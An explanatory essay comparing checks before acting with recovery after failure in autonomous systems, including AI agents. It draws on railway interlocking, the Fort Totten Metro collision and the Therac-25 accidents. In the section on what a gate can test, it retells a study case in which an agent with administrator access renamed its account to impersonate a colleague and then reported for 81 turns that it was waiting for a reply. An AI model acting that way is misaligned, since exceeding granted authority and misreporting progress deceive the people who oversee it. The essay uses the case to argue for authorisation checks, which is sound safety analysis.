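# Permission-based and execution-based control of autonomous systems: checking conditions before acting or recovering after failure

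## Checking before acting and recovering afterwards

A controller for a machine, a robot or an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and changes things outside itself) can deal with bad conditions before acting or after a failure. A permission-based system starts an action only after checking that the required conditions hold. An execution-based system starts the action, watches for failure, and then retries the action, repairs the damage or undoes the changes.

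Two coffee machines show the difference. The first does not brew until a sensor under the spout detects a cup. The second brews on command, and if it detects coffee in the drip tray, it stops the pump and cleans up. The first machine costs more to build and occasionally fails to pour when a cup is in place. The second has neither drawback, but it wastes coffee when the cup is missing, and cleaning up cannot undo a burn if somebody's hand was under the spout.

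The machine with the cup sensor comes from Jang-Woo Wi's *Under what declared conditions is this action allowed to begin?*, a short proposal of May 2026 about AI systems that control physical products. Wi splits such a system into a "permission layer", which decides whether an action may begin, and a "performance layer", which carries it out. The permission layer compares the current state with conditions that the manufacturer has declared, and if it finds no cup, it stops and prompts the user for one. It has no role in how good the coffee is. Wi thinks that public debate lacks this permission step. People know AI from chatbots and code generators, which nearly always do what the user requests, so they jump from an AI that makes coffee to an AI that presses the nuclear button. Wi argues that the question becomes one of design once an action has declared starting conditions.

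A longer companion document, *Physical AI Safety*, turns the idea into nine questions and blocks the action if any of them is unanswered. The manufacturer declares the physical limits, and the user declares the purpose and gives approval. The AI may connect these declarations but may not fill a gap by guessing, even if its guesses are right 99.99% of the time, because nobody would be responsible for the remaining cases. For example, suppose a pet feeder has a limit of two feeds a day, and the owner has scheduled a feed for eight in the evening but has already fed the cat twice by hand. The system asks the owner to resolve the conflict. The document contains no experiment and acknowledges that nobody has proved nine questions to be enough. It also describes its approach as a rearrangement of existing ideas, which is fair because engineers have long built interlocks, gates inside a machine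 or signalling system that keep an unsafe action from starting.

### Terms

A *precondition* is a condition that must hold before an action may start, such as a cup being under the spout. The *gate* is the mechanism that checks the preconditions and allows or blocks the action. *Recovery* is anything a system does after a failed or harmful action. The system may retry, make a new plan, restore an earlier saved state (*rollback*), or take a new action, such as refunding a payment, to offset an effect it cannot undo (*compensation*).

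Gates make two kinds of error. A *false permit* allows an action that the gate should have stopped, for example because the sensor mistook a spoon for a cup. A *false block* stops an action that should have gone ahead. A stricter setting on the same sensor usually reduces false permits but increases false blocks.

A *fail-safe* gate stops the action when the gate or its sensors develop a fault. A UT Austin lecture on agents that run unattended applies the same principle to software, with a comment in the sample code warning programmers never to treat an unavailable operator as implied permission. Fail-safe design does not protect against a sensor that works but gives a wrong reading. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* argues that a safety layer depends on the independence of its evidence, and considers a robot whose action model and safety layer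 share one obscured camera view, so that a person hidden from the action model is also hidden from the safety layer.

Every gate works from a *state estimate*, the system's stored picture of the world, which may be wrong or out of date. A *stale check* is one whose result was true when the gate made it but is no longer true when the system acts, as when somebody takes the cup away between the detection and the pour. Shajari (2026) gives a trading example in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. An agent's order is approved under version 41 of its authority and waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it under the old limit. Shajari's remedy is to stamp each approval with its version and reject the order if that version is no longer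 current when the order is about to execute. He tested this only against a simulated broker. The problem is older than software. Architecture & Governance's *After 'Allow'* compares it with the written permits that authorise hazardous industrial work, and cites guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that a permit may need to be withdrawn and a new one issued when a site changes.

### What a gate can test

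Designers use gates to check whether an action can succeed, whether it is safe and whether it is authorised. These are separate questions, but they look like one for the coffee machine because the cup affects both success and safety. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a case in which they had different answers. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The renaming was bound to succeed, since the account had the necessary rights, and it put nobody in danger, so a gate that tested only for success or physical safety would have allowed it. But the task gave the agent no authority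 to alter the user directory.

In AI research, preconditions were first used to determine whether an action would succeed. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program represents each possible action by an operator with a name, a set of preconditions and a set of effects. An earlier technical note (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gives the example of pushing an object from place x to place y, which requires both the object and the robot to be at x. When the planner applies an operator, it deletes facts that may no longer be true from its model of the world and adds the new ones. It searches for a chain of operators that ends in a model where the goal is provably true. The preconditions for pushing a box don't include whether a person is in the way or whether anyone wants the box moved, unless the programmer adds those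 conditions.

STRIPS also separates planning from execution. The planner tests preconditions against its model, and the routines that move the robot run later. The planner assumes that an action changes only the facts its operator mentions. This greatly reduces what the program has to prove, and it is harmless in an empty room. But if someone else moves the box after the plan is made, the plan's precondition checks are out of date. Later robots needed to check preconditions again just before acting, and some learned them from experience instead of using a programmer's formula.

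### When a gate pays

Whether a system should check before acting depends a good deal on what it can repair afterwards. *POLAR* (2026) uses the definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort the actions of AI agents into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because the agent can delete it. Sending an email is compensable, because the agent can send a correction but cannot take back the first message. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. They also prove that a better planner cannot remove the effort of undoing an action once the agent has taken it. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it means in practice that only different tools or a different order of work can reduce that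 effort.

These classes suggest splitting the loss from a failure into two parts. Let *R* be the loss from carrying out recovery and *U* the expected loss that recovery cannot repair. Let *p* be the chance that conditions are bad. The gate's false-permit rate *m* is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its false-block rate *a* is the share of good cases it stops. Each check adds a loss of *c*, each false block *B*, and each correct block *D*. *D* is above zero because the coffee remains unmade and someone has to fetch a cup. The expected losses are as follows, with *c* always added to the gate's row.

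| | Conditions bad (chance *p*) | Conditions good (chance 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act first | *R* + *U* | 0 |
| Gate | *m*(*R* + *U*) + (1 − *m*)*D* | *aB* |

Acting first costs *p*(*R* + *U*) on average. The gate costs *c* + *p*[*m*(*R* + *U*) + (1 − *m*)*D*] + (1 − *p*)*aB*. Subtracting the terms they share shows that the gate is cheaper when

*p*(1 − *m*)(*R* + *U* − *D*) > *c* + (1 − *p*)*aB*.

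The left side is the expected loss that the gate prevents, which is the probability of bad conditions, times the fraction of them that the gate catches, times the loss avoided with each catch. The right side is the loss from running the checks and blocking good actions. If correctly blocking an action causes as much loss as the failure would, the left side is zero and no gate is worth using, however accurate it is.

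An example with invented numbers shows how far *U* dominates. Suppose conditions are bad once in a hundred attempts (*p* = 0.01), and the gate misses 15% of those cases (*m* = 0.15) and wrongly stops one good action in two hundred (*a* = 0.005). The loss is 0.01 for a check, 1 for a block, whether correct or mistaken, and 2 for a recovery. The last row of the table adds the option of never acting.

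| | *U* = 0 | *U* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Left side (harm averted) | 0.0085 | about 85 |
| Right side (price of the gate) | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Expected cost, acting first | 0.020 | 100.02 |
| Expected cost, with the gate | 0.026 | 15.03 |
| Expected cost, never acting | 1 | 1 |

Acting first leads to a smaller total loss than checking first with a gate when recovery repairs everything. When a failure also causes an unrepairable loss, *U*, of 10,000, the total loss from acting first is nearly seven times that from using the gate. The two totals are equal when *U* is about 0.76, which is less than the loss from one needless refusal.

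In the last row, where *U* is 10,000, the gate has a lower cost than acting first but fifteen times the cost of refusing outright, because 15% of the bad cases get through and each has a cost of 10,002. The gate's false-permit rate would have to fall below about 1% for it to beat refusal at this value of *U*, so the action should not be taken with so weak a check.

The same structure has existed in medicine for decades. A doctor who suspects a disease can leave the patient alone, order a test, or treat at once. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for an imperfect test. Below the lower one, the disease is too unlikely to be worth testing for, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. With the numbers above and *U* at 10,000, the system should act without a check if the chance of bad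 conditions is below about two in a million, use the gate if it is between that and roughly seven in ten thousand, and refuse or find a better check if it is higher.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a closely related rule to AI agents' tool calls, the requests by which an agent runs a command or changes something outside the model. Under its rule, a check is worth making when the expected harm it removes outweighs the burden of checking. For example, a search and an irreversible transfer of money might each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and a gate based on uncertainty alone would treat them alike. The researchers compared ways of allocating checks in a simulation of 120,000 actions, repeated 20 times, with the same computing budget for each method. Ranking calls by uncertainty alone left 14.75% of simulated tasks with a harmful side effect, compared with 7.02% for their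 method. A much simpler gate ranked calls by the chance of error times the consequence and did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to a human for approval.

In the same simulation, verifying only the calls that change something left the same rate of harmful side effects as verifying every call, 15.47%, with 0.42 times the verification effort. Verifying look-ups as well raised the share of tasks completed without an error but prevented no serious harm. All of these results rest on assumed figures for how well the checks work. For instance, automatic verification is assumed to let 42% of errors through, and a human approver 4%. The simulation can therefore rank rules for deciding which calls to check, but it is not evidence that real checks catch what the simulated ones did.

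### What the formula leaves out

Designers seldom know *p*, *m* or *a*. The false-permit rate is the hardest to estimate because it can be measured only when conditions are bad. If conditions are bad once in a hundred brews, ten thousand brews will include about a hundred such occasions, but if they are bad once in a million, there will probably be none. Expert judgement is a poor substitute. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, revisit a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test. They also explain that few clinicians use Pauker and Kassirer's method because it requires a figure for every loss in advance. They suggest starting instead from the probability of disease and working out how much worse failing to treat would have to be than treating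 needlessly. A patient with a 20% chance of disease warrants treatment only if failing to treat would be at least four times as bad, and a doctor can often judge that without assigning a number to either. The break-even *U* of 0.76 serves the same purpose here. Someone who cannot say whether the loss from a wrong deletion is 500 or 50,000 can still say that it is greater than the loss from one needless refusal.

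An action with a low average loss can still carry a small risk of disaster. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored and possibly outdated information, therefore adds a second test. The expected loss must be low and no higher than the loss from abstaining, and the probability of a loss above a set size must stay under a limit.

A permission check can also fail because of conditions nobody listed. The cup may be upside down or already full. AI researchers call this the qualification problem, because the list of things that must be true for an ordinary action to work has no natural end. A bench test of the cup sensor therefore understates the false-permit rate. It measures how often the sensor reports a cup that isn't there, but the true rate also includes spills that happen when the sensor correctly detects a cup. *Physical AI Safety* discusses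 a heater whose maker knew that it should never run unattended but did not declare it. The document assigns responsibility for the resulting accident to the maker, which may be right as a matter of liability, but the gate still let the heater start.

The formula also assumes that a check is separate from the action and takes less effort. Sometimes the only way to find out whether a drawer is locked is to pull it. Software engineers face this problem when they change a component that other programs depend on. In the experiments of *Software World Models* (2026), the planner could check whether the change would break one dependent program, or run a trial across the system that revealed all the damage at once. Checking every program gave a return of 0.826 when each check carried a penalty of 0.01, and 0.780 when the penalty was 0.02. A trial run belongs to both designs because it is an action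 with its own effects that serves as a check for a larger action. It works best when it is easy to undo. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that a model with a body loses much of this advantage, because software can guarantee dry runs and rollbacks that become only estimates in the physical world.

Recovery also assumes that somebody notices the failure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the original error was already in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Restoring the agent's own saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed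 again. A language model annotated the runs, with one instance reading each, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover successfully. Still, the study suggests that *R* should include the work of detecting failures, and that much of what looks recoverable in theory belongs in *U*.

### Systems that do both

Most real systems combine a check before acting with some means of recovery. Even the nine questions in *Physical AI Safety* cover more than whether an action may start. Its sample rules for a "keep warm" function forbid starting while a certain other function is running, but they also stop the heating at a target temperature and cut it off after 600 seconds in case the sensors fail. The UT Austin lecture recommends keeping a record of each consequential action by an unattended agent. Before the action, the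 system records the intended change, its predicted effects and a plan for rollback or compensation. It tests the preconditions again at execution and records the observed effects afterwards.

Recovery often requires a check of its own before the system acts again. Suppose an agent sends a payment and receives a timeout. The payment may have gone through, so a retry could pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper around the agent's tools that first looks for the intended result in the outside world and allows a retry only if the result is missing.

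Permission can also depend on the prospect of recovery. Before an action takes place, *POLAR* works out a concrete sequence of recovery steps and shows it to whoever must approve the action. The reviewer can then see whether recovery is possible before deciding whether to refuse.

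## Railway interlocking

Railways have built permission checks into their equipment since 1843, when the first mechanical interlocking went into service at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London. By 1873, the London and North Western Railway alone had 13,000 interlocked levers. Pulling one of these levers slid a steel bar into place to block any conflicting lever. Engineers later implemented the same rules with electrical relays and, from the 1980s, with software.

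### One junction, two routes

Suppose a main line and a branch line join and continue as a single track. Signal 1 guards the junction on the main line, and signal 2 guards it on the branch. The movable rails where the lines meet, called points in Britain and switches in America, have one position for each line. The two routes conflict because both use the points and the track beyond them.

1. A signaller requests the route that starts at signal 1. The interlocking refuses if the branch route is already in use or a train is standing on the points.
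2. A motor moves the points to the main-line position, and a lock holds them there.
3. Electrical detectors called track circuits must show that every section of the route is empty.
4. The interlocking locks signal 2 at stop.
5. Signal 1 changes to proceed.

Under the US federal signalling rules, eCFR's *Part 236*, a proceed signal must depend on the position of the points, not just on the command sent to them. The signal's circuit must run through a contact that the points or their lock operate. If a stone holds the points open by more than a quarter of an inch (three-eighths on some mechanisms), the contact must not register them as closed.

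The check continues after the signal changes. If a section of the route becomes occupied or the points move out of position, signal 1 returns to stop. Engineers call this the closed-loop principle. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, defines it as verifying every condition for a permission before the permission "can be initiated or maintained".

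Approach locking protects a train that is too close to stop when its signal changes from proceed to stop. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Locking, approach* defines it for trains within a specified distance of the signal. Suppose signal 1 is at proceed for a fast main-line train, and the signaller decides to let a branch train go first. Signal 1 goes to stop at once, but the points stay locked and signal 2, which controls the branch, stays at stop until a timer runs out. The delay gives the main-line train time to stop. If it can't stop before the signal, it runs onto points that are still set for it, with no train coming from the branch.

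Once the train's first wheels pass the signal, route locking holds the points ahead of the train. The interlocking may release each section as the train clears it, so the branch train does not have to wait for the first train to clear the whole route. Because the detectors sometimes fail to detect a train for a moment, the federal rules do not allow a gap of five seconds or less to release the locks on newer power-operated points.

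These locks prevent a check from going stale. Shajari's remedy was to reject outdated approvals, but an interlocking keeps the points and the conflicting signals from changing until the train has gone through.

### Verifying the logic

A junction has a limited number of points, signals and track sections, so engineers can examine the logic exhaustively or prove it correct. *Why does it fail?* (2026) illustrates one method with a small track layout. The engineers first write the safety condition without reference to any particular railway. They add a description of the layout, which makes the condition specific, and then a model of the actual interlocking. They must then prove that the interlocking shows a green light only when it is safe to do so.

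In model checking, another method, a program explores the states that a design can reach. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) applies the model checker ProB to a model of a rail yard interlocking, first published by the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial and later extended by others. The researchers found a bug and published a corrected version. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), which concerns the data behind the European Train Control System, cites a field demonstration in which ProB ran a formal model live to control real trains.

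The US rules for computer-based signalling call for verification, which checks that engineers built the product correctly, and validation, which checks that it was the right product to build. Railways must also test approach, time and route locking on installation, after any modification and at least every two years. Every month, they must check that power-operated points do not lock when obstructed.

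A proof of the logic can still rest on a false input. It shows that the signal stays at stop when a track section reads as occupied, but it takes the reading itself as given. (Software can also get the check itself wrong, as the Therac-25 radiation machine did.)

### The track circuit

The American inventor William Robinson built his first automatic signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. A train's wheels pressed a lever beside the track, which closed an electrical circuit and set the signal to danger. A second lever further along reset it. The railway was satisfied, but Robinson was not. *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (American Railway Association, 1922) lists three weaknesses he found. If a train broke in two, the front half would reset the signal and leave the rear half unprotected. A train entering from a siding would never touch the first lever. If a wire broke or the battery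 failed, the signal would show "all clear" even with a train on the track.

All three are false permits, and Robinson's 1872 design dealt with them by reversing the role of the current. He insulated a stretch of track from its neighbours and connected a battery across the two rails at one end and a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other. While the track is empty, current runs through the rails and energises the relay, which keeps the signal at clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails and short-circuit the relay. The relay loses power, and a counterweight pulls the signal to danger.

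A broken wire or a dead battery also cuts the current, so the track shows as occupied. A broken rail usually has the same effect. Carriages left behind by a broken coupling still connect the rails, so their section continues to show as occupied. The relay responds to a train and a fault in the same way, which is safe because the next train should stop in either case. The drawback is a false block every time the equipment fails. The federal rules now require this closed-circuit design for nearly all control circuits that affect the safety of trains.

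Robinson's circuit is safe when the current disappears, but it can give a false permit in two ways. Rust, sand or grease can insulate the wheels from the rails, so that the current reaches the relay even though a train is present. Stray current from another source can also reach the relay and produce a false permit if it resembles the right current.

### The Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people on the moving train died, including its operator, and 52 people were taken to hospital.

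The Metro's control system used a more elaborate track circuit, which sent a coded audio-frequency signal through the rails. If the signal reached the receiver, the system treated the section as empty. It also sent maximum-speed commands through the rails, but only in sections where it had detected a train. A train that received no speed command stopped by default.

Five days before the accident, a crew replaced a component that fed the signal into a 738-foot section called B2-304. To make the circuit work, they raised the transmitter power from 30% to 55%. At that setting, an amplifier gave off stray pulses that travelled through the metal equipment racks to the receiver, which registered them as the real signal. The fault was so sensitive to the setting that when investigators tried the same equipment at 30% and at 60%, the stray pulses did not hide a train.

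From then on, the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. This caused no accident for five days because each undetected train lost its speed command, slowed down and coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again. On the afternoon of the accident, train 214 was following another train closely and its operator was driving manually. It entered B2-304 at about 25 mph, below the permitted 45. When it lost its speed command, it stopped entirely inside the faulty section.

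Train 112, running automatically behind train 214, had correctly received a 0 mph command at 4:56:41 and stopped. At 4:57:20, with train 214 now undetected, the command changed to 55 mph. Train 112 accelerated towards the stationary train and hit it less than a minute later.

The control logic was correct for an empty track, but the system had wrongly registered the track as empty. The missed detection stopped train 214, as a fail-safe design should when a signal disappears, but it also let train 112 proceed. The fail-safe stop left train 214 standing in the one section where the system could not detect it.

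The operator of train 112 had little chance to correct the error. Trains routinely stopped behind one another and moved off again during rush hour, so she had no reason to distrust the command. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train until it came partly into view at 1,180 feet and fully into view at 470 feet. She applied the emergency brake. The NTSB calculated that even if she had braked the instant the train was fully visible, she would have hit it at about 24 mph, or about 44 mph if she had braked three seconds later. The damage indicated an actual impact speed of about 49 mph.

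### Missed warnings

The control system calculated speed commands from current occupancy readings alone and did not store earlier ones. A train cannot leave a section without entering the next, so a record of the previous minute would have shown that something was wrong. Software in the control centre looked for such patterns, but each week it raised about 3,000 alarms for sections that wrongly read as empty and 5,000 for sections that wrongly read as occupied. Staff had classed these alarms as minor, and the software cleared them after a minute. It also deleted more than 1,000 apparent trains a week that it classified as errors, and shortly before the collision it removed train 214 from the screen. The screens used the same track circuits as the speed commands, so they gave the controllers no independent evidence.

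Maintenance testing missed the fault because of where technicians placed the test conductor, which they laid across the rails to imitate a train. During a routine inspection after the repair, they placed it near the transmitter, and B2-304 passed. Investigators later found that detection was reliable only in that part of the section, and that the circuit failed to detect the conductor at all in the middle.

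In 2005, a Metro circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two trains in succession, and the operators behind them avoided collisions only by braking when they saw the trains ahead. Engineers then wrote a better test procedure, which checked each circuit at several points, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew of it. The repair crew's leader said she had tested B2-304 at three points and found no problem, though later tests and the recorded data call this into question. She did report that the circuit was flickering between occupied and empty. Her report became a work order, but nobody acted on it before the accident, and a supervisor told investigators that the mentality was now to "move trains."

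The NTSB recommended that the Metro withdraw that generation of equipment, test its remaining circuits regularly and analyse every foreseeable way the system could fail to detect a train. It also recommended software that would compare occupancy readings as they arrived and prompt staff to stop or slow trains when one disappeared from the readings. Other recommendations concerned the older carriages, which had crumpled badly, and the weak outside supervision of the Metro. Federal signalling rules exempt city metros not connected to the national network, and the agency responsible for public transport had no power to issue its own safety regulations.

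### Permissive working

A train sometimes has to enter a section that already contains another train, for instance to couple to it, share a platform or queue for a depot. British railways call this permissive working and allow it at listed locations. The driver must proceed with caution and must not treat a signal cleared for the train in front as permission to follow. The signal must return to danger and clear again before the second train passes it, so that its driver does not rely on a check made for the first.

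This deliberately relaxes the check before movement and relies on the driver to see an obstacle and stop, which is reasonable at low speed. The American equivalent, "restricted speed", means slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and never above 20 mph. The federal rules require a signal's circuits to prove that the track is clear and the points are correctly set only for indications more favourable than "proceed at restricted speed". In the earlier formula, going slowly reduces *U*, the loss that recovery cannot repair, so a less thorough check is enough.

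The Metro had a similar arrangement. With the control centre's permission, an operator driving manually could move without speed commands, and the train control system held the train to 14 mph. Train 214 came fully into view at 470 feet, a distance a train covers in about 23 seconds at 14 mph and six and a half seconds at 49 mph. The operator of train 112 was in effect the last check against a collision, but she was travelling at a speed meant for track that the system had proved clear.

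### Why railways suit gates

A train can move only along its track, so the gate has few actions to check. The conditions for permission are also few. The federal rule for an ordinary block signal, which controls entry to a stretch of line, requires the most restrictive indication if a vehicle is in the block, points are out of position, a derail (a device that forces a runaway off the track) is wrongly set, or the detection or control circuit has lost power. Equipment can sense each of these. The railway also controls the points and signals that could invalidate a check after it is made, whereas a warehouse robot cannot control the movements of people nearby.

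Blocking a train usually causes a delay (a small *D*), while a false permit can kill people (a large *U*), which favours a gate even if it produces many false blocks. False blocks still matter, though, because staff can learn to ignore the equipment, as the Metro's staff did after thousands of false alarms.

Railways can also measure the false-permit rate, which is hard to do where bad conditions are rare. Each passing train tests whether the circuit in every section it occupies detects it. The Metro had stored these readings for years, and data from the Rosslyn circuit showed the fault as far back as 1988. After the Fort Totten accident, engineers began checking the previous day's readings twice a day.

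A train can normally stand still without harm, provided that the system has its correct location. Stopping some other systems can itself cause an accident. An AI agent can usually stop safely, but one with command-line access can issue an endless variety of commands, and no sensor can detect whether the owner still needs a file.

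## The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, had faults in the check itself, whereas at Fort Totten the control logic was correct but the sensor reading was false. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven of the machines. They gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of the patients died from the effects. No official body investigated the accidents as a series. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed them in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

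The doses below are estimates in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads, and a whole-body dose of 500 rads kills half of the people exposed.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of her cancer | Unknown, possibly the counter |
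| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure | Skin grafts; minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died after five months | Fast edit |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 4,000–25,000 in re-creations | Died after three weeks | Fast edit |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill | Counter |

### Two beams and a turntable

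The machine accelerated electrons and used them in two ways. For shallow tumours, it aimed the electrons directly at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, the electrons hit a target that turned their energy into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so this mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong.

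A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off there. The crucial precondition for firing the beam was therefore that the turntable was in the right position for the selected mode. If the X-ray current came on without the target and filter in place, a concentrated electron beam would hit the patient.

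An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks to enforce safe operation and separate circuits to monitor the spreading of the beam. It could run without its computer, which added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL chose not to duplicate all of these protections and relied on software for much of the protection instead. One program moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches and determined whether the beam could fire. One programmer wrote it over several years, building on code begun in 1972 for an even older model.

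AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 but left out programming errors. The analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, with no justification for either figure.

### The fast edit

The operator at Tyler had entered many prescriptions and typed quickly. In March 1986, she typed "x" for X-rays out of habit when she needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom of the screen. The console displayed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned on the beam. Several parts of the program had been running at the same time:

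1. When she typed "x", the program stored the mode and energy in two bytes of shared memory. One byte controlled the turntable and the other controlled the beam settings.
2. A data-entry routine read the second byte, loaded the settings for X-rays and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the program marked the prescription as complete.
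4. The operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over. Another routine read the new turntable byte and set the turntable for electrons.
5. The program should have noticed the edit while it was adjusting the magnets. However, it looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and it cleared the flag after the first of several delays. It missed any change after that.
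6. When the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine found the prescription marked as complete and moved on without loading the settings for electrons.

The turntable was now set for electrons and the beam for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities finishes first. The failure also involved a stale check, because the "complete" mark recorded that the cursor had reached the command line but not whether it was still there.

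The gate checked that the values set by hand in the treatment room matched those on the console, which is what "verified" meant. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software ever compared the turntable's position with the beam settings, the check that would have protected the patient.

After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. An AECL engineer tried the same steps but could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the engineer had to type fast. As a stopgap, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable its switch with electrical tape. AECL later changed the program to check for edits until all the magnets were set, and added a marker to show when the cursor was away from the command line.

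### The counter

The January 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, and then gave the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. While the machine was being prepared, a setup routine ran several hundred times, waiting for everything to be ready. It used a variable called Class3 to indicate whether the turntable needed checking:

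1. On each pass, the setup routine added 1 to Class3.
2. A separate task read Class3. If the value was anything but zero, the task checked the turntable and recorded a fault if the position was wrong. If the value was zero, it skipped the check.
3. If the setup routine found no recorded fault, it let the treatment go ahead.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. In binary, 255 is 11111111. Adding 1 gives 100000000, which has nine digits, and the byte keeps only the last eight. Starting from zero, the count goes as follows.

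| Pass | Value of Class3 | Turntable check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Runs |
| 2 | 2 | Runs |
| 255 | 255 | Runs |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
| 257 | 1 | Runs |
| 512 | 0 | Skipped |

The operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 returned to zero, so the program skipped the check and recorded no fault, although the turntable was still in the mirror position. The patient was due to receive 86 rads that day, but when the operator turned on the beam, it fired at full energy with no target in place and no magnets spreading it.

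AECL repaired the software by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on every pass instead of adding 1. Counting had been unnecessary because any nonzero value would trigger the check.

The design was the opposite of Robinson's track circuit, in which a loss of current sets the signal to danger. In the Therac-25, an overflow produced a zero, which the program took to mean that no check was necessary. A fail-safe version would have kept the beam off until the program had confirmed the turntable's position.

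Ordinary testing was unlikely to find either fault. The program skipped the turntable check on about 0.4% of passes, and the omission caused harm only if the operator acted at that moment. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, a later account of the accidents, notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL took this reliability as evidence of safety, although few of those runs would have tested the gate.

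### Pressing "proceed"

The Therac-25 could stop in two ways when it detected a problem. A "suspend" required a complete reset. After a "pause", the operator could resume by pressing the P key, for "proceed", up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Pauses were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

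The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to these messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. In training, she had learned that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. She had learned from the pauses to expect no harm from pressing P, and people who approve an AI agent's actions can develop the same habit.

In the March 1986 accident, the console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second beam hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. In the earlier accident at Hamilton, the operator had pressed P four times, and the display read "no dose" after each attempt.

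The readings were too low because the beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers, the instruments that measured the dose. Pressing P was a retry, and like repeating a payment that timed out, it risked performing the same action twice, but a radiation dose cannot be reversed.

Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL in November 1985 to require a full reset after any dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three. It did not accept the full reset for dose malfunctions until December 1986, after both Tyler accidents.

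### The same error on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 had run some of the same software for years without comparable injuries. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the fault on his centre's Therac-20. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, then stopped for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and traced this to the software error behind the Tyler accidents.

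On the Therac-20, the error was only a nuisance because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, regardless of what the program had stored about the prescription. This is the best evidence in this case for a separate gate, since the same error occurred on both machines but injured patients only on the Therac-25.

The Therac-20's interlocks had also hidden the software error. Users saw blown fuses but had no reason to suspect the software, and AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25. A gate that works well can therefore make the system it guards look safer than it is. If someone had investigated why the fuses were blowing, AECL might have learned of the fault before it removed the interlocks.

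### Independence

An overdose requires the controller to set up the beam wrongly and the gate to miss the error. Its probability is

*P*(controller error) × *P*(gate misses it, given that error).

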